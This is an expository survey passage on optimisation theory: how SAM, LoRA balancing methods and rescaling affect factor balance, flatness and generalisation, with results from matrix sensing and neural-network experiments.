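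SAM can change the recovered solution even when the factors start equal and stay equal. Moon, Si and Yun (2026), in *Minor First, Major Last*, study classifiers in which each input feature has its own coefficient, a product of L scalars. With L = 1, SAM approaches the same maximum-margin direction as gradient descent. With L = 2, a variant that shifts every weight by ρ behaves differently. On a single example with positive features μ_j, the factors of feature j obey, up to a common change of speed,

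dw_j/dt = μ_j(w_j − ρ)

while w_j is positive. Factors that start above ρ grow, and those that start below it shrink to zero. SAM can therefore discard the strongest feature because of its starting weights, whereas gradient descent eventually favours it. Standard SAM with L = 2 has the same final direction as gradient descent if the loss reaches zero, but it can rely on weaker features early in training.

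### Fine-tuning with low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a large model by freezing each chosen weight matrix and adding a product of two thin trainable matrices. One of these factors usually starts with random entries and the other at zero, so the product is initially zero and the factors are unbalanced.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters, on small labelled datasets. They tracked the difference between the factors' squared norms in an early, a middle and a late layer, using a different dataset for each. SAM clearly reduced the difference compared with SGD.

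They then replaced SAM with a direct correction, balancedness-aware regularisation (BAR), which doesn't need the second gradient that SAM computes at each step. BAR multiplies one factor by 1 + αη and the other by 1 − αη at each step, where α sets the strength, so their product changes only by a factor of 1 − α²η². One version, oBAR, shrinks the factor with the larger norm. The other, nBAR, imitates SAM's effect on outer products by shrinking the factor with the smaller gradient.

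The table gives average scores, mostly accuracies. The last row is a text-generation test, scored by overlap with reference texts.

| Model and test | LoRA | With SAM | With oBAR | With nBAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, few examples, six tasks | 80.0 | 81.3 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| OPT-1.3B, few examples, six tasks | 77.6 | 78.4 | 78.5 | 79.2 |
| RoBERTa-large, larger datasets, five tasks | 85.3 | – | 85.7 | 85.9 |
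| GPT2-medium, text generation | 54.99 | – | 55.15 | 55.20 |

The gains are small and uneven. On OPT-1.3B, nBAR's lead over plain LoRA falls from 1.6 points to about 0.5 without one task whose scores varied by about four points between runs. oBAR, the version that aims directly at equal norms, never had a higher average than nBAR.

The saving in running time is much clearer. In a question-answering test on OPT-1.3B, SAM took 3.54 times as long as plain LoRA, and BAR took 1.03 times as long. Part of SAM's extra time came from 32-bit arithmetic, which it needed for stability, while the other methods used 16-bit. On RoBERTa-large, BAR removed 74% of SAM's extra running time.

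BAR also acts on each adapter separately. SAM spreads a single uphill step of length ρ across all the adapters, which in the worst case slows the balancing of each by a factor proportional to the square root of the number of adapters.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-LoRA*, raise a different objection to SAM on adapters. If G is the gradient for the full weight matrix, moving the two factors uphill changes that matrix in a direction close to

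W_2 W_2^T G + G W_1^T W_1.

The factors therefore limit which directions SAM can test. In a T5-base model fine-tuned to judge whether sentences are grammatical, SAM found the flattest solution with respect to the adapter weights, but the loss still rose sharply when Liu and colleagues perturbed the full weights. They propose training a second, temporary adapter to increase the loss while the first is trained to reduce it, so the directions tested no longer depend on the factors being trained.

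## Do balanced solutions generalise better?

Balance by itself cannot improve a factorised model's test error, because the model's output depends only on the product of its factors. For example, the factors (2, 2) and (20, 0.2) both give the prediction 4x, although the sharpness under the loss (4 − w_2 w_1)² is 16 at (2, 2) and 800 at (20, 0.2).

Dinh and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, used the freedom to rescale layers to challenge the claim that flat minima generalise better. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, multiplying the first layer by α > 0 and dividing the second by α leaves the function unchanged, but divides the first layer's second derivatives by α² and multiplies the second layer's by α². A suitable α therefore makes any minimum with a nonzero Hessian as sharp as we like. They also considered the volume of the region around a minimum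 where the loss stays nearly constant. This volume is infinite at every minimum where both layers are nonzero, so it cannot rank these minima.

A small completion problem shows how rescaling can reverse a ranking. Suppose we know three entries of a 2 × 2 matrix, all equal to 1, and the missing bottom-right entry is also 1. A two-layer model with two hidden neurons can fit the known entries while predicting any value x for the missing one. The table gives the trace of the Hessian of the sum of squared errors on the known entries.

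| Factors | Predicted x | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 1 (correct) | 12 |
| Same product, one factor times 10, the other divided by 10 | 1 (correct) | 600 |
| Balanced | 0 (wrong) | 14.3 |

The rescaled model is correct but far sharper than the wrong one. Balance doesn't determine x either, since every x has a balanced factorisation. If training starts at balanced factors with x = 0, the loss is already zero, so the weights never change.

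Rescaling no longer matters if we compare the flattest factorisation of each product, because the least trace over all factorisations depends only on the product. Here the least trace is 13.9 for x = 0 and 12 for x = 1, which is the lowest value for any x. Gatmiry and colleagues make the related point that a theorem showing that the flattest solutions generalise well does not rule out sharp solutions that also generalise well.

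Balance can therefore affect test error only indirectly. When several products fit the data, a training method that favours small or flat factors may favour one of those products. The balance of the starting weights can also change what a network learns.

### When the data leave a choice

If the training inputs span the whole input space, linear regression with squared error has a unique best product, YX^T(XX^T)^{-1}, where the columns of X are the inputs and those of Y the desired outputs. It therefore cannot be used to test for a preference among products. Kamber and Parhi note that a linear network trained on such data has the same global minima as a factorisation of this matrix, provided no hidden layer is too narrow. All these minima have the same test error, even if the labels are noisy. Balance could still affect a model whose training stopped early.

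Ding and colleagues study matrix sensing, where many products can fit the data. The observations of an unknown d_2 × d_0 matrix M of rank r are

b_i = ⟨A_i, M⟩,

where ⟨A_i, M⟩ multiplies matching entries of the two matrices and adds the results. The model W_2 W_1 can have any number of hidden neurons from r upwards. A solution counts as flat if it has the least scaled trace among all pairs of factors that fit every observation.

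Ding and colleagues prove that if the entries of the A_i are independent standard Gaussians and the number of observations m exceeds a constant times r(d_0 + d_2), then with high probability every flat solution recovers M exactly. For example, a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 3 has 10,000 entries but only 591 degrees of freedom, and m only needs to exceed a constant multiple of 591.

Balance enters the proof through the formula for the scaled trace,

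2m(‖C_2 W_2‖_F² + ‖W_1 C_1‖_F²),

where C_2 is the square root of Σ A_i A_i^T/(m d_0) and C_1 that of Σ A_i^T A_i/(m d_2). For a given product W, the expression is smallest when the reweighted factors C_2 W_2 and W_1 C_1 are balanced, and its least value is 4m‖C_2 W C_1‖_*. The flat solutions are therefore those whose product has the smallest weighted nuclear norm among the products that fit and that the model can represent.

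The measurements must then ensure that this product is M. With enough Gaussian measurements, C_1 and C_2 are close to the identity, so the weighted norm is close to the ordinary nuclear norm. The measurements also nearly preserve the size of low-rank matrices, in that the root-mean-square value of ⟨A_i, X⟩ is within about 10% of ‖X‖_F for every X of rank up to 5r. This *restricted isometry property* rules out a second low-rank solution, because the difference between the two solutions would be a nonzero low-rank matrix that every measurement maps to zero. Many high-rank matrices still fit the data, but they have larger nuclear norms.

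The guarantee is weaker for matrix completion. The isometry property fails because a rank-one matrix can have a single nonzero entry, and if that entry is missing, every observed entry is zero. Ding and colleagues instead assume that the singular vectors of M spread over many rows and columns, and that each entry is known with probability p. They bound the nuclear norm of the error by a chosen fraction γ of ‖M‖_*, provided p is large enough. For a d × d matrix with fixed rank and γ, the required p shrinks as 1/√d, ignoring logarithms. Minimising the nuclear norm directly recovers M exactly with p shrinking as 1/d.

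The gap may come from the proof. In tests on random rank-2 matrices, flat solutions recovered the true matrix almost as often as nuclear norm minimisation, in both completion and sensing. Ding and colleagues found the flat solutions by solving a convex problem, not by training factors, so these tests do not show that gradient descent would reach them.

Another of their theorems gives exact recovery for a network with only one trainable layer, the incoming weights, so there is no pair of layers to balance. The network squares the total input of each hidden neuron and adds the results with fixed output weights of 1 or −1. With Gaussian inputs and enough examples, the solutions with the least Hessian trace still compute the target function exactly. Flatness again favours a small nuclear norm, this time of the matrix that defines the quadratic function.

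### Recovery with more layers

Gatmiry and colleagues extend the link between flatness and the nuclear norm to every depth L of at least two, using the ordinary trace. They assume that the mean squared measurement of every rank-one matrix lies within a fraction δ of its squared Frobenius norm. The least trace for a product W that fits the data is then within a fraction δ of its value for a fully known matrix,

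2L(d_0 d_L)^(1/L) ‖W‖_*^(2−2/L).

This expression increases with the nuclear norm at every depth. The flattest solution therefore has a nuclear norm at most (1 + δ)/(1 − δ) times the smallest possible.

Gatmiry and colleagues use the assumption about the measurements to extend this formula to incomplete data. With more than two layers, balance contributes little, because the factors with the smallest trace are usually unbalanced.

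With a single measurement A, their proof shows what replaces balance. Let G_j be the gradient of the measured value ⟨A, W⟩ with respect to layer j. At the least trace,

G_{j+1}^T G_{j+1} = G_j G_j^T,

which is the balance equation with gradients in place of weights.

The bound on the nuclear norm leads to a bound on test error. For n Gaussian measurements, with n above a constant times r(d_0 + d_L), the flattest solution's expected squared error on a new measurement is, with high probability, at most a constant times

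((d_0 + d_L)/n) ‖M‖_*² (log n)³.

The proof first shows that the nuclear norm of W is at most three times that of M, then bounds how well matrices within that norm limit can fit random labels. Unlike the two-layer theorem of Ding and colleagues, this result does not guarantee exact recovery.

Gatmiry and colleagues tested the prediction on a 60 × 60 matrix of rank 3 with 600 Gaussian measurements, using 2, 3, 5 and 10 layers. They trained with SGD, adding fresh label noise at every step, which earlier theory links to a falling Hessian trace. The Hessian trace and the product's nuclear norm fell together, the nuclear norm approached its smallest possible value, and the test loss dropped sharply. SGD without label noise ended with a much larger test loss.

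For comparison, the matrix of least Frobenius norm that fits 600 such measurements has an expected error of 83% of ‖M‖_F². The theoretical bound is too loose to explain the measured errors. If its unspecified constant is 1 and the three singular values of M are equal, it allows an error of about 157 times ‖M‖_F². The experiment also changed the product itself and did not track the imbalance, so it supports a link between flatness and recovery but does not isolate the effect of balance.

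Whether a preference for flatness favours low rank also depends on how flatness is measured. When the loss compares every entry, the lowest sharpness (largest Hessian eigenvalue) that any factorisation of a matrix can reach depends only on the matrix's largest singular value. It is therefore the same for diag(1, 1) and diag(1, 0), so a preference for low sharpness would not favour the lower rank. A preference for a low Hessian trace would, because the lowest trace is smaller for diag(1, 0), whose nuclear norm is half as large.

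### Balanced factors with opposite preferences

Two selection rules can both favour balanced factors and still lead to very different solutions. For an unknown sparse vector written as an entrywise product of L vectors, Ding and colleagues show that minimising the Hessian trace requires the L factors of each nonzero entry x_i to have equal magnitude and penalises the entry by roughly |x_i|^(2−2/L). Weight decay also favours factors of equal magnitude, but its penalty is |x_i|^(2/L). The table omits constant coefficients.

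| Rule | Factors | Penalty | One entry of 1 | 100 entries of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least trace or weight decay | 2 | \|x\| | 1 | 1 |
| Least trace | 4 | \|x\|^1.5 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Weight decay | 4 | \|x\|^0.5 | 1 | 10 |

With four factors, weight decay favours the single large entry, while flatness favours the hundred small ones. Ding and colleagues tried to recover vectors with one to five nonzero entries out of 1,000 by minimising the flatness penalty. They recovered the vectors exactly with two factors, but the error grew substantially as they added more, up to ten.

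Full matrices behave differently under Gaussian measurements because their off-diagonal weights add to the curvature even when those weights are zero. This is why Gatmiry and colleagues find a nuclear norm at every depth. Their result also depends on the measurements. If the only measurement is the trace of W, and W is symmetric with non-negative eigenvalues, the least Hessian trace is proportional to the sum of the eigenvalues raised to the power 2 − 2/L. As L grows, this sum approaches the squared Frobenius norm, which does not favour low rank.

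### Sharpness and test error in nonlinear networks

Much of the evidence that flat minima help practical networks generalise is correlational. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) describes a 2019 study in which Jiang and colleagues compared more than 40 possible predictors of generalisation and found that sharpness measures did best. It reports a high correlation between sharpness and test accuracy in its own experiments. Gatmiry and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger batches increased both sharpness and test error. They also cite a study in which flatter language models could do better on later tasks than others with the same pretraining loss. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) reports a strong correlation between generalisation and a newer measure of sharpness.

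These studies compare networks that compute different functions, so they do not contradict Dinh and colleagues. Ordinary training probably avoids the extreme rescalings that would make sharpness useless as a predictor. A correlation among trained networks therefore does not imply that rebalancing one of them would improve its predictions.

Wen, Li and Ma (2023) give stronger evidence against a general rule in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*. They proved that flatness implies good generalisation for two-layer ReLU networks in some settings. In others, some of the flattest models generalised badly, and training methods that reduce sharpness also failed to find good solutions. In a third group of settings, some of the flattest models again generalised badly, but the same methods still found good solutions, which low sharpness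 alone cannot explain.

Two papers from 2025 add counterexamples. Mason-Williams (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, found that tighter decision boundaries can increase sharpness even when a classifier generalises perfectly. Sharpness can therefore reflect the function a task requires, not just memorised training data. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) found that solutions trained on large datasets tended to look sharp when measured on a smaller dataset, yet performed better than the flat minima found by training on the smaller one. This shows that the flattest solution available need not be the best, but not that sharpness itself helps, because the larger dataset supplied extra information.

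### Changing the balance but not the starting function

A direct test of balance would take networks that compute the same function with differently scaled weights, train them to the same training loss, and compare their test errors. Few experiments seem to hold even the starting function fixed.

In *Path-SGD*, Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro (2015) ran an early experiment on unbalanced networks. They trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 4,000 neurons on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and photographs of house numbers. To unbalance a network, they picked a hidden neuron at random 2,000 times. Each time, they multiplied the neuron's incoming weights by a random number, typically about 10, and divided its outgoing weights by the same number. Both SGD and the adaptive optimiser AdaGrad then did much worse, and their errors were often too large to fit in the plotted range.

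Rescaling a neuron's weights by 10 makes the incoming weights change 100 times more slowly relative to their size, and the outgoing weights 100 times faster. Path-SGD, the method the paper proposes, corrects for this and follows the same path from either start. Under the ordinary optimisers, training error rose along with test error, so the experiment mainly shows that extreme imbalance obstructs learning. In the paper's "balanced" networks, the neurons had similar incoming norms, which is a different condition from zero imbalance.

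Milder imbalance can help generalisation. In the hierarchical task of Kunin and colleagues, networks needed fewer examples when the first layer started with smaller weights and the last layer with correspondingly larger ones.

In *Path-conditioned training*, Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval (2026) rescale a ReLU network once, before training. They choose the rescaling that makes gradient descent act as evenly as possible on the products of the weights along each path through the network. They do not aim for zero imbalance. In a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the rescaling raised the best test accuracy from 77% to 80%. Fully connected networks reached 99% training accuracy in up to 1.5 times fewer epochs, though the benefit shrank at larger step sizes.

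The same paper tested equinormalisation, which is closer to balancing because it repeatedly rescales the network to reduce a weighted sum of squared weights. Equinormalisation gave no improvement in either experiment. In toy models, the rescaling with the smallest weights also has the smallest gradient and the smallest Hessian trace, but Lebeurrier and colleagues show that these criteria differ in larger networks. A gain from one rescaling rule is therefore not evidence for balance in general.

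Other researchers rescale the weights during training, which is called teleportation. *Symmetry Teleportation for Accelerated Optimization* (2022) moves the weights to a point with the same loss but a larger gradient. On MNIST, this made training loss fall much faster with SGD but had little effect on validation loss. With AdaGrad, validation loss got worse. *Improving Convergence and Generalization Using Parameter Symmetries* (2023) used one teleportation at epoch 20 on CIFAR-10 to change the sharpness. Moving to a flatter point slightly improved validation loss, and moving to a sharper one had no effect. The teleportation preserved the loss only on the batch used to compute it, so part of the change may have come from altering the function the network computes.

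*Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), whose algorithm builds a network one neuron at a time, notes that rescaling can also change which neuron is added next, even though the current output stays the same. For low-rank adapters, the correction meant to equalise the norms barely changes the product at each step and raised average scores by less than one point.

Starting imbalance may matter less under standard training recipes, partly because weight decay shrinks any imbalance that gradient flow would conserve. Das and colleagues found that starting scale had a large effect under SGD with small steps and no weight decay. The effect vanished when they used a step size of 0.1, momentum, weight decay and augmented training images, and accuracy reached 94.2%. However, they varied the overall scale of the weights, not the balance between layers.
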